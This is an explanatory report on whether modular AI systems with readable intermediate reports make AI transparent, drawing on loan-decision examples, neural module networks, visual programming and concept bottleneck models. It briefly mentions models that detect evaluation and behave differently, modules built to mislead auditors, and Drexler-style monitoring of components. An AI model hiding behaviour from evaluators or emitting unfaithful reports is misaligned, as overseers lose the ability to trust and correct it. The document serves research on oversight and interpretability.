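# Modular AI systems with human-readable outputs as a route to transparency

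## The proposal and the four questions it has to answer

A modular AI system consists of separate components, each with its own job, instead of a single network trained to get from the input to the answer. Some researchers want to use modular systems to make AI transparent. In their designs, each component passes on something a person can read (a number, a label, a line of code, a sentence), so that anyone who wants to know how the system reached an answer can follow these outputs in order. Rule-based expert systems offered something similar decades ago. The newer and more doubtful hope is to keep the outputs readable when the components are neural networks that nobody fully understands.

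### Why a large network is hard to inspect

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. What it computes depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers used in this arithmetic. Engineers don't pick these numbers; instead, a training program runs an example through the network, measures the error, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how such networks work, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

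A trained network usually has no single part that stands for a concept such as a person's income. Individual units respond to several unrelated concepts at once. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) attributes this to networks storing more concepts than they have dimensions, by laying them along directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Larger networks are even harder to understand. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post that argues for breaking big models into smaller connected pieces, includes a guess that researchers might soon understand a network of about 500,000 parameters well enough to rebuild it, and compares this with a hypothetical large model of 300 trillion. Both figures are rough, but even if either were off by a factor of a hundred, the large model would still be millions of times bigger.

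Barez and colleagues give several reasons why the obvious fallback, black-box testing, falls short. This method feeds the system many inputs and checks the outputs. Two models can agree on every test input even though one uses features that will hold up elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. Test questions also end up in training data. Some models recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently, which is the hardest of these problems to detect from outputs alone.

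### A loan system in three modules

Suppose a bank wants software that decides on loan applications. It could train one network on past applications, with documents going in and "approve" or "refuse" coming out. Or it could build three modules. A *module* is a component of an AI system with a named job, an input and an output. The first extracts the applicant's income from payslips and bank statements, the second rates how stable the applicant's job is, and the third makes the decision. Each hands on a *report*, the human-readable output of a module. The *trace* is the full record of the reports that the system produced while handling one case. For one applicant it might look like this:

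| Module | Input | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Payslips, bank statements | Monthly income: €2,100 |
| Job stability | Contract, work history | Stability: high (permanent post, six years) |
| Decision | The two reports above, the sum requested | Refuse (income too low for the repayments) |

The applicant complains, and an auditor (a bank employee, a regulator, or an expert acting for the applicant) compares the first report with the payslips. She finds that the payslips show €3,100, enters the correct figure, reruns the decision module, and gets an approval. Now that she knows which module failed, the bank can repair it without changing the other two and search its records for other applicants whose payslips have the same layout. With the single network, she would have had the documents and the refusal, and could only have guessed at the cause by varying the documents and seeing how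 the answer changed.

She has benefited from *auditability*, which is how well an auditor can find out from the records what a system did, why, and where it went wrong. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a language for writing AI workflows, defines auditability as the ability to trace exactly what each step "saw and did". What a step saw is easy to overlook, but a record of outputs is of limited use if nobody can reconstruct which inputs a module had when it produced them.

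Keeping such a record need not take much work. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) describes a design in which the steps communicate through plain text files in folders, so the record exists as soon as the system has run, and the auditor only has to open the files.

There is also a real lending model of roughly this shape. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the American credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default, and *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents one of the entries. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) explains that the model sorts the facts about an applicant into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four facts each. Each subscale yields a probability of default, and a second layer combines the ten probabilities into one. A reviewer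 can read the modules as well as their reports, because each subscale is a sum of step functions, which assign a set number of points to each range of values. But FICO's data consisted of 23 facts that a person could already understand. The bank in the example starts from scanned documents, so at least its first module will probably be a neural network, whose report the auditor can read but whose internal workings they can't.

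That gap can cause problems. A *faithful report* matches what the module computed, so readers can rely on it to explain the module's behaviour. Suppose the bank uses *end-task training*, in which it trains all three modules together to predict whether a customer will repay, without checking the reports in between. This training doesn't require the number in the "income" field to represent income. If a number that mixes income with the applicant's age predicts repayment better, training will push the first module to output that number, still labelled "income".

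Another problem is a *side channel*, a route by which information reaches a later module without passing through the reports. The bank's engineers might give the decision module the full application file along with the reports, because this improves accuracy. The trace would then show income and job stability, although the refusal may have been based on the postcode. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a set of design rules for systems made of many AI components, requires every module to declare all its inputs and outputs, and forbids shared state and hidden channels. NormCode likewise gives each step only the inputs that the plan names for it.

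### The case for building this way

The oldest argument is about reliability. Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes what he took to be a common view, though perhaps not a consensus. Black-box testing gives some confidence that a system will behave as intended. If people can also inspect how the system works, they can check it in more ways. They can look for rules that contradict each other or, for some logic-based systems, prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Muehlhauser quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who say that an auditor may be able to discover why a decision tree made a judgment but may find this nearly impossible with a complicated neural network.

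Muehlhauser raised some doubts himself, and they apply fully to modular systems. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with two hundred nodes, but he asked whether the same holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. In a footnote he added that a network with hundreds of nodes is not necessarily clearer than a neural network if its nodes don't match human concepts. In the loan system, then, the auditor would learn almost nothing from three reports called "factor 1", "factor 2" and "factor 3".

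*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a case for modular AI that does not require the modules to be readable. Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services, each built for a task and combined as needed, and he contrasted these with "opaque, unitary agents". Much earlier writing on advanced AI had imagined a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler wrote that deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so, and he thought it unwise to count on seeing inside the services. In his account, control comes from the boundaries between them. Developers decide what information each component receives and what they train it to do, and they can monitor what passes between components.

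Drexler argues, in a step close to a proof, that a component cannot pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. So if no module in the loan system receives the applicant's religion, no later module can get it from an earlier one. He grants that inference blurs this limit, and in practice it can blur it a good deal. A module could, for example, infer something about an applicant's religion from a payslip issued by a church school. Drexler also points out that a monitor can watch the pattern of requests to other services. A system that organises food production would normally call on services that prepare and deliver food, so a call to one that synthesises neurotoxins ought to raise an alarm. Developers can also test components separately, outside the larger system in which an agent might have reasons to deceive them.

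Drexler acknowledges that well-behaved components can combine to produce unexpected and harmful behaviour, but he thinks avoiding this is easier than confining a self-modifying agent. He may be right, but the problem could still be hard. His argument is conceptual, with no experiments behind it. His approach would help people oversee what a system is working on more than it would explain any single answer, and readable reports are an addition to it.

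In a later essay on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler argues against merging planning, deciding, carrying out the work, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". He adds that these roles can be separated without dividing up the competence, since a large and very capable model could fill any of them. Because modularity in this sense allows powerful components, it does not by itself make the components easier to understand.

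Some proponents argue that it is easy to train a network to imitate a procedure people already understand, but extremely hard to extract an understandable procedure from a network. They conclude that developers should at least stop encoding known steps in parameters. In their view, several black boxes joined by ordinary readable code are better than one large black box, because anyone can read the connections between them. They think Cicero, the system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, which had a language model and a separate strategy engine, is a better pattern than the general-purpose models that have since become dominant. They also think developers would give up little by splitting systems up, since users might not notice whether a product used one model or five, and the product might be just as capable. The claim about capability is a guess, and if splitting a system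 up makes it much less accurate, developers will have a strong reason not to do it.

The most radical version would replace most of the black boxes with plain code. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose that large language models write this code and that reviewers accept or reject it one change at a time, as programmers already do with each other's work. Small neural networks would handle narrow tasks that code alone cannot. The powerful model that writes the code would stay confined to a laboratory, and only the audited code would leave it. Segerie and Gédéon cite the chess program Stockfish as a precedent. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, it already played at a superhuman level, and its rating had risen from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

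Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge the proposal's weak point, which is that nobody knows whether plain code, or a mixture of code and small networks, can match a large network at tasks such as Go or general image recognition. They bet that human programmers failed at such tasks because they are slow and few, and that language models could supply the missing labour. *Limits to Legibility* illustrates a related worry with AlphaGo, a Go program whose search through possible moves is easy to follow but whose neural network is not.

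The prototype gives some idea of the drawbacks of a modular design. It recognises one class of photographs, mostly of daisies, by identifying named parts. Small networks detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, each with about 90% accuracy. A tiny network combines petals and disk into "flower head" with 85% accuracy, and another uses flower head, leaf and stem to decide whether the image belongs to the class. On a test set that was half flowers of this class and half other images, the final decision was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single network of about 1,000 parameters. Random guessing would score 50%, so the modular version lost more than a third of the single network's improvement over chance. It also used nearly four times as many parameters in total.

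Another result from the prototype is more encouraging. Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with one trained separately on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably drop. If the next network had depended on quirks of the first detector, accuracy should have dropped. But this was one swap in one small system, and a person had to sort the image segments by hand because the language models the researchers tried were too unreliable. They list as open questions whether a complex network can be split into separate reviewable parts and whether people would understand those parts. They consider their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility.

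### Two neighbouring ideas

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several approaches to transparency that people tend to conflate. One is to build more transparent agents out of components that are still black boxes (he too calls this open agency). Another is to make the networks themselves less opaque, which is usually called interpretability.

Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour, for instance by switching parts off and watching what changes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that the conventional wisdom for decades was that this was impossible. Researchers have since done it for particular mechanisms. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful explanations come from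 narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems.

Interpretability research differs from the modular proposal in who chooses the vocabulary. An interpretability researcher has to discover which concepts the network learned in training and then show that the network uses them, whereas the bank decides before training that there will be an income figure. The bank therefore has to know in advance which figures matter, and a report that leaves out something important will make the decisions worse. The two approaches can work together, since the bank could use interpretability methods to check whether the income module computes what its label suggests.

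Mixture-of-experts models are easier to confuse with the proposal, because they too consist of specialised parts. Many of the largest language models have this design. For efficiency, a small gating network sends each piece of the input to a few out of many sub-networks, the "experts", so that only a fraction of the model runs at any time. Each expert outputs a list of numbers that no person can read, and the model blends it with the output of other experts.

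The experts also don't divide the work by subject, with one for law and another for medicine. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that they specialise in fine-grained linguistic and semantic operations, and that their units are less prone to mixing unrelated concepts than those of ordinary networks. That helps researchers who study the model afterwards. Still, as *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes, the usual analyses show how often the model uses each expert but reveal little about what the expert has learned. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) describes small models in which every expert is a shallow decision tree that a person can read, and these come much closer to the modular proposal. Large language models still differ from the proposal because their experts specialise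 but don't produce reports.

### Four questions

Whether a modular system is transparent in fact depends on four things, which can come apart from each other.

1. Is each report faithful? A module's name settles nothing. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules of one AI agent system, all with names from theories of the mind, and the auditors' possible verdicts on each ran from "real algorithm" through "renamed heuristic" to "name without definition". The bank faces the same question about "job stability: high", which might or might not have come from a computation about the job.

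2. Does the next module use only the report? It may use more, through a side channel. It may also use less. The same audit asked whether each module's result ever reached an output, and it gave no credit for a result that ended up in a log or a display unless it could change what the system did. A decision module that ignored the income report would leave the bank with a trace that looks just as orderly as before.

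3. Do the reports together explain the whole? Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025), in *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, point out that explaining each model in a system can leave the system itself opaque. Suppose the income module runs slightly low for freelancers and the stability module slightly low as well. Neither error would look like much on its own, and the refusals would come from the two in combination. Boundaries can also hide things. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that auditors lose sight of data flows where these cross from one component or organisation to another, which is exactly where the modular proposal expects to gain visibility.

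4. Can an auditor use the reports in practice? Three lines about one loan are easy to read. A system with hundreds of modules and millions of cases produces more than anyone will read, and then Muehlhauser's questions about scale and interfaces return. The auditor may also face a component built to mislead. One reader of the constructability proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write code that passes for innocent and does something harmful. Could an auditor with a limited number of hours find the step that went wrong, and would she find it sooner than with the outputs of a single network?

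## Experiments on neural modules assembled into programs

The most direct tests of whether modules do the jobs they are named for come from research on neural module networks, a design for answering questions about pictures. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). Their system has a set of small neural networks, such as one meant to find dogs and one meant to name colours, and connects a different selection of them for each question.

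### From a question to a program

A parser, software that analyses grammar, first reduces the question to a short expression. A question about the colour of a truck becomes color(truck), and a question about whether the picture has a circle beside a square becomes is(circle, next-to(square)). Fixed rules then assign a module to each part. The innermost words get modules that search the picture and output a heatmap, which is a grid of numbers. For "truck", the numbers should be high where there is a truck and low everywhere else. Modules further out shift a heatmap or merge two of them, and the outermost module turns the result into an answer.

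Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, work with a later version whose modules mark boxes in the picture. One of their examples is the sentence "all the dogs are black", which the system has to judge true or false. The program checks whether the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
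```

If the picture shows two dogs and only one of them is black, a reader would expect these reports:

| Module | Expected report |
|---|---|
| find[dogs] | Two boxes, one around each dog |
| filter[black] | One box, around the black dog |
| count, applied to all dogs | 2 |
| count, applied to black dogs | 1 |
| equal | False |

This trace is nearly ideal for an auditor. If the system answered "true", she could see whether it had overlooked a dog, misjudged a colour or miscounted.

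Nothing in the usual training forces a module to do what its label says. Andreas and colleagues used end-task training, so the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. They stress that a module's label is just a convenient notation. The "cat" module becomes a cat detector only if that helps the whole network answer questions about cats.

They thought it generally would, and their first results were encouraging. On yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, the system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. Training it only on shorter questions did not reduce its accuracy on questions that needed six modules. The heatmaps they inspected also looked right.

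Questions about photographs were harder, and the module network alone scored 42.7% on a large set of them. Andreas and colleagues raised the score to 54.8% by adding a second network, which predicts an answer from the wording of the question, and blending its prediction with the modules' answer. The second network can use grammatical details that the parser drops. For example, the parser produces the same program for "what is flying?" and "what are flying?", although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". The second network can also learn that bears are usually brown. But it makes the system harder to audit, because a prediction based on bears in general can affect the answer without appearing in any heatmap.

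The programs were sometimes wrong too. A manual check of 50 programs suggested that the parser handled 80–90% of simple questions correctly but often made mistakes on complicated ones. For example, it turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) tested the same parser on longer questions and found that it often fell back on a default program amounting to "what thing". For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" it did produce program fragments, but none mentioned the cylinder.

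### Right answers from wrong reports

For several years researchers judged the modules mainly by looking at a few examples, although a 2018 study asked people to detect failures from the module outputs. Subramanian and colleagues systematically compared module outputs with correct ones on two datasets. NLVR2 consists of true or false sentences about pairs of photographs, and experts drew the boxes that each module should output for 536 examples. DROP consists of questions about a passage of text, many requiring counting, sorting or arithmetic. For 215 of these questions, annotators marked the stretches of text that each module should select.

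In the image experiments the researchers also gave the system a ready-made program for every sentence, so a bad parser can't explain the results.

The researchers scored each image module by comparing the boxes it selected with boxes that the expert drew. An object detector proposes the boxes, and the module gives each one a probability. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5, and as correct if the area it shares with one of the expert's boxes is more than half of the area the two cover together. *Precision* is the fraction of selected boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the fraction of the expert's boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The researchers computed F1 for each example and averaged the results. Even perfect modules could reach only 0.89, because the detector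 does not always propose a suitable box.

| Version of the system | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, small counter that allows for overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small counter, restricted word inputs | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small counter, direct training of "find" and "filter" | 69.6 | 0.36 |
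| Small counter, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

With the flexible counter, the system was almost as accurate as the single network, but its reports were nearly worthless. Precision and recall each averaged 0.39, but they were rarely high in the same example, so F1 was 0.11. In the example of the dogs, a basic version correctly answered "false" although "find" had missed one of the two dogs. Anyone who trusted that report would have counted one dog and one black dog, and expected "true".

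The faithfulness score compares a module's report with what a person would have marked, whereas a report is faithful if it matches what the module computed. A module that searches for safety pins but is bad at recognising them therefore also gets a low score. Scores varied a lot with the object, from 0.71 for dogs to 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins, so poor recognition probably explains part of the gap between 0.47 and 0.89. It can't explain all of it, because replacing only the counter raised the score for "find" from 0.12 to 0.31. The score also doesn't detect leakage, since a correct report could still carry extra information in the exact size of its probabilities.

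The scores also depend on the scoring rule. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped a correct one, the flexible version scored 0.25 and the best version 0.62. The best version scored well above the flexible one under every rule they tried.

### How one module takes over another's work

The flexible counter receives both the probabilities from the modules before it and the visual features of the boxes, which are numbers that encode what each box looks like. With these features, it can count the black dogs without relying on the earlier modules. When the final answer is correct, training has little left to correct, so "find" and "filter" never get a clear signal about what to output. In one case, "find" gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the counter still produced the correct number, three.

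The simplest fix is a counter that can only count. Subramanian and colleagues tried one that adds up the probabilities and has no parameters. Training can correct a wrong total only by changing the probabilities, which pushes "find" and "filter" towards their intended functions. But adding probabilities can give the wrong count. Twenty boxes with a 5% probability each add up to one dog even if there is no dog, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count it twice. Another counter, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlaps and unlikely boxes but has no access to the visual features. It recovered some of the lost accuracy at the same faithfulness.

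Word inputs caused a similar problem. Modern language networks represent each word by a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the sentence. In filter[red](find[car]), the numbers for "car" may therefore already contain "red". "Find" can then learn to select only red cars, making "filter" redundant. In another example, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the word's representation also reflected "eating" and no llama there was eating. Blanking out all the other words before computing the representation allowed "find" to mark the llamas correctly. On its own, this change raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

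The researchers also trained modules directly on intermediate answers, which someone has to supply. For images, they first trained "find" and "filter" on simple questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", from another dataset with labelled objects. This raised faithfulness to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. Using both remedies raised it to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower than the flexible version's. Guessing on true-or-false sentences should get about half of them right, so 2.5 points is roughly an eighth of the flexible version's gain over guessing. That is a small loss for anyone who needs the reports, though 0.47 is only about half of the maximum.

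For text, the researchers used a different score. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities on the correct stretches, the score is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + …), so lower is better. Direct training on intermediate answers, which came from rules for guessing the relevant numbers and dates, improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised the score for final answers, from 65.3 to 65.7.

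Some DROP questions don't fit any combination of the predefined modules. For these, the system has a bypass module, "extract-answer", that takes the answer straight from the passage. When the parser chooses it, the whole program can be this single step, with no reasoning in the trace to read. The bypass also harms the other modules, because they get no training on questions that use it, while the network that encodes the passage learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing the bypass improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

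Leaving out a module that the task needs has a similar effect. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the "find" module should find all the touchdowns and another module should pick the longest. Without the second module, "find" has to do both. A version without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4 for faithfulness, where lower is better. Subramanian and colleagues call this a deterioration because their best version scored 6.5, though it is still better than the 11.2 of the version without direct training.

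The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules help a system handle new kinds of question. They might, because each module would do the same job wherever it appeared. For images, the researchers tested programs longer than any in training, programs with more "filter" steps, and programs that combined two modules the system had never used together. The more faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. For text, they trained on questions about maximum and "greater than" and tested on minimum and "less than", with correct programs supplied. Training the modules directly raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. It's not clear why the results differ so much. The image modules may still have been too unfaithful for the benefit to appear, or the extra training on numbers and dates may have helped the text system for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

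### Does end-task training ever divide the work properly?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied modular systems in a setting so simple that they knew the correct division of labour in advance. In one of their tasks, the system receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that indicates which of several rules applies. The correct output is y = α·x₁ + β·x₂, where each rule has its own α and β. The system has as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module handles one rule. Every module computes an output, and the system adds these up, weighted by how active each module is.

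The researchers trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Some were single networks, some were modular systems that learned which module to activate, and some had the correct assignment of modules to rules built in. To measure specialisation, the researchers tabulated how active each module was for each rule and calculated the distance between this table and the nearest perfect one-to-one assignment.

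The systems with the built-in assignment usually performed best, so specialisation helped, especially with many rules. The systems that had to learn the assignment specialised more than random activation would, but not fully. Some modules hardly ever activated while others covered several rules, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing the active module from the rule label alone helped only slightly. The learned modular systems generally beat single networks, but often by a small margin, so anyone looking only at accuracy could easily have concluded that the modules were working as intended.

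These were toy tasks, and Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model. The failure they found also differs from the one in the image experiments, where the program already determined which module ran when. Those modules still performed each other's tasks because they ran in a chain and training scored only the final output. Specifying in advance which module runs when is therefore not enough to keep modules to their own tasks if a later module can compensate for an earlier one.

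### Programs that call ready-made models

Later systems avoid the problem by not training the modules together. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes the program. GPT-3 receives example instructions paired with handwritten programs, followed by a new instruction, and writes a program in the same style without access to the picture. Each line calls one of 20 modules. Some are vision models that other researchers had already trained, and others are ordinary code for cropping, counting or comparing. An interpreter runs the lines in order and assembles a visual summary of each step's input and output.

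*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) describes a closely related system that writes ordinary Python code. To answer how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the code finds eight muffins and two children and divides eight by two.

VisProg and ViperGPT each beat the general question-answering model that it uses as a module. On a sample of GQA, a collection of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5% and its question-answering model scored 47.8%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for its model. Networks trained on GQA scored much higher, up to 72.1%, so avoiding joint training reduced accuracy at the time.

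Gupta and Kembhavi also read the traces to see why particular cases had failed, then reworded the instructions, for instance asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". The score for tagging people and objects in pictures rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy at image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. The traces clearly helped with diagnosis, but Gupta and Kembhavi measured these gains on the same set of instructions, so the rewording might not carry over to new cases.

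Surís and colleagues cite the 2020 experiment as a reason to give up joint training, and write that their own approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The claim has some merit. The object detector's developers trained it to detect objects long before anyone used it in the muffin program, so it had no opportunity to learn the next module's job. A reader can also redo the division. But the guarantee is limited, because the trace only records which steps the system took and what each returned. The system can still choose the wrong steps, and a step can return a wrong value.

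Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 VisProg traces per task and found that wrong programs were the leading source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of cases. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) later examined VisProg on 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few wrong programs, with most errors coming from the vision models.

Counting errors in this way can miss wrong programs that happen to produce the right answer. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when such systems answer correctly, the program is wrong 33% of the time. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) also finds a large gap between the accuracy of programs and the accuracy of answers. This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether there are any men to the right of the brown horse,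 a program that ignores "to the right of" will still correctly answer "no" whenever the picture contains no men. *ViUniT* mostly used fairly small language models to write the programs, and the rate may well be lower with current models.

*ViUniT* (2025) borrows a method from software engineering to reduce the number of programs that are right for the wrong reasons. A language model describes test pictures and the answer a correct program should give for each, an image generator draws the pictures, and the system runs candidate programs on them. Panagopoulou and colleagues report that this reduced the number of such programs by 40%. In the supplement, they report that accuracy fell from 45.8% to 44.4% in one of six comparisons after a second round of repairs, and they suggest that the repairs had disturbed programs whose answers were right by luck. The drop is small enough to be noise, but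 the explanation is plausible, and this effect would give developers who watch only accuracy a reason not to repair such programs.

A correct program can still fail because a module returns a wrong value. In an example from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, the program must determine whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. It finds the objects and sends the right questions to a question-answering model, but the model gives "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop, and the final answer is wrong. An auditor could spot this by comparing the module's answer with the picture, but would not learn why the model made the mistake. A program can also request something that a module handles poorly. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) notes that a detector may find a "white mug" easily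 but struggle with a "microwaveable mug", even though a program that requests the second looks reasonable.

The bypass can also occur in ViperGPT. Its question-answering module accepts any question about a picture, so a program could pass it the whole question, leaving a trace with one uninformative step. For questions about videos, the last step gives GPT-3 a description of the scene and a list of possible answers. GPT-3 might choose one using general knowledge about what people tend to do, much as the network added in 2015 could guess that a bear was brown.

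There are still few good measurements of how often the intermediate results are right. Surís and colleagues called it impractical to evaluate each module's output, because nobody had labelled the correct outputs. Instead, they replaced modules one at a time with a version that provides no information, such as a "find" that always returns the entire picture, and recorded how far performance fell. This can show that the rest of the program depends on a module's output, but not that the output is usually correct.

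*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) runs a program, records the value of every variable and labels each step. This separates faulty logic from a module's own mistake, such as returning "dog" where the task required "Labrador". Even so, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine images and code, describes the existing measures as mostly indirect. It calls for tests of whether an operation brings out the relevant evidence, not just whether it runs. For example, a command to crop a picture can run without error but cut away the object in question.

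Evaluations of the newest systems also mostly measure the accuracy of final answers. *VisualCoding* (2026) presents a system that builds up a library of reusable visual programs. On 194 questions that a comparison system had failed in all four attempts, these programs handled 88 and answered 81 of them correctly. That is a large gain in accuracy, but it does not show how many of the 81 answers came from correct intermediate steps.

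## Experiments on models that decide through named concepts

Neural module networks build a different program for each question, so researchers needed experts to work out what each module should output. Concept bottleneck models are easier to check because they use a fixed list of concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the first of two modules predicts whether each concept on the list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", applies. The second module predicts the species from those outputs alone. Koh and colleagues gave the design its current form in 2020, though versions of it go back to 2009.

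Many of the experiments use a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The collection includes the correct value of every concept. Researchers can therefore check the first module's reports directly, or enter the correct values by hand to see what the second module outputs.

### Two modules and three ways to train them

In the usual notation, x is the input, c is the list of true concept values and y is the correct answer. The first module, g, turns the input into reports, ĉ = g(x), and the second module, f, turns the reports into an answer, f(ĉ). Each report is typically a number between 0 and 1, which a reader takes as the probability that the concept is present. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three training schemes that Koh and colleagues introduced:

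- In independent training, the first module learns to predict the true concepts from the input, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The modules only meet once training is over.
- In sequential training, the first module learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first module's reports, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both modules learn at the same time, and training minimises a single sum:

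total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures how wrong the answers are, the concept loss measures how wrong the reports are, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Setting λ to zero gives end-task training, which allowed the image modules in the previous section to perform each other's tasks. Raising λ trains the first module more strongly to report the concepts correctly.

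The design also allows *interventions*, in which someone changes a report by hand and checks whether the rest of the system responds as the report's meaning implies. The bank's auditor intervened when she corrected the applicant's income and reran the decision. In experiments, researchers usually replace the reports with true values one at a time, in random order, and record the accuracy after each step. If the second module uses the concepts as their names suggest, accuracy should rise.

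De Fauw and colleagues (2018) applied a two-stage design to eye disease. The first network turns a retinal scan into a map that labels the type of tissue at each point. The second network uses this map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist. An ophthalmologist can compare the map with the scan to look for mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues also reported that referrals remained accurate with maps from a different type of scanner, which suggests that the second network did not depend on quirks of the original images. However, a map contains far more information than a list of yes-or-no concepts, so it can contain more patterns that affect the recommendation without any clinician noticing them.

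### Correct reports that carry extra information

Suppose the bank trains the modules of its loan system jointly, and two applicants both have permanent jobs. The job-stability module outputs 0.93 for one and 0.97 for the other, and a reader correctly takes both scores to mean "stable". But if people in wealthy postcodes repay more often, training can push the module to give them slightly higher scores. A decision module that approves applicants above 0.95 and refuses those below would then separate these two by postcode, even though postcodes appear nowhere in the trace.

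*Leakage* is information in a report beyond what a human reader would take from its label. Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H(y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone has seen a report. The mutual information I(a; y) measures how much of this uncertainty disappears once someone knows a. The true value of a concept already reveals something about the answer, or the concept would not be worth listing. Task leakage occurs when the report on concept i reveals more about the answer than the true value does:

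I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

Leakage between concepts occurs when the report on one concept reveals more about another concept than the true value does:

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

Applicants with stable jobs tend to earn more, so even a clean report on job stability carries some information about income. Only information beyond what this correlation explains counts as leakage. Leakage between concepts can make a system more robust, because the second module can partly recover a misread concept from the other reports. But it also means an auditor who corrects one report may unknowingly remove information about another concept.

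Parisini and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a toy task in which the answer y is true if at least one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, y is true three-quarters of the time, and H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing c₁ removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty. A first module might report c₁ as 0.95 when it is true, 0.4 when only c₂ is true, and 0.05 when both are false. With a cut-off at 0.5, every report on c₁ is correct. But the report also reveals y, because y is false only when the report is 0.05. It carries all 0.81 bits of information about y, half a bit more than c₁ itself.

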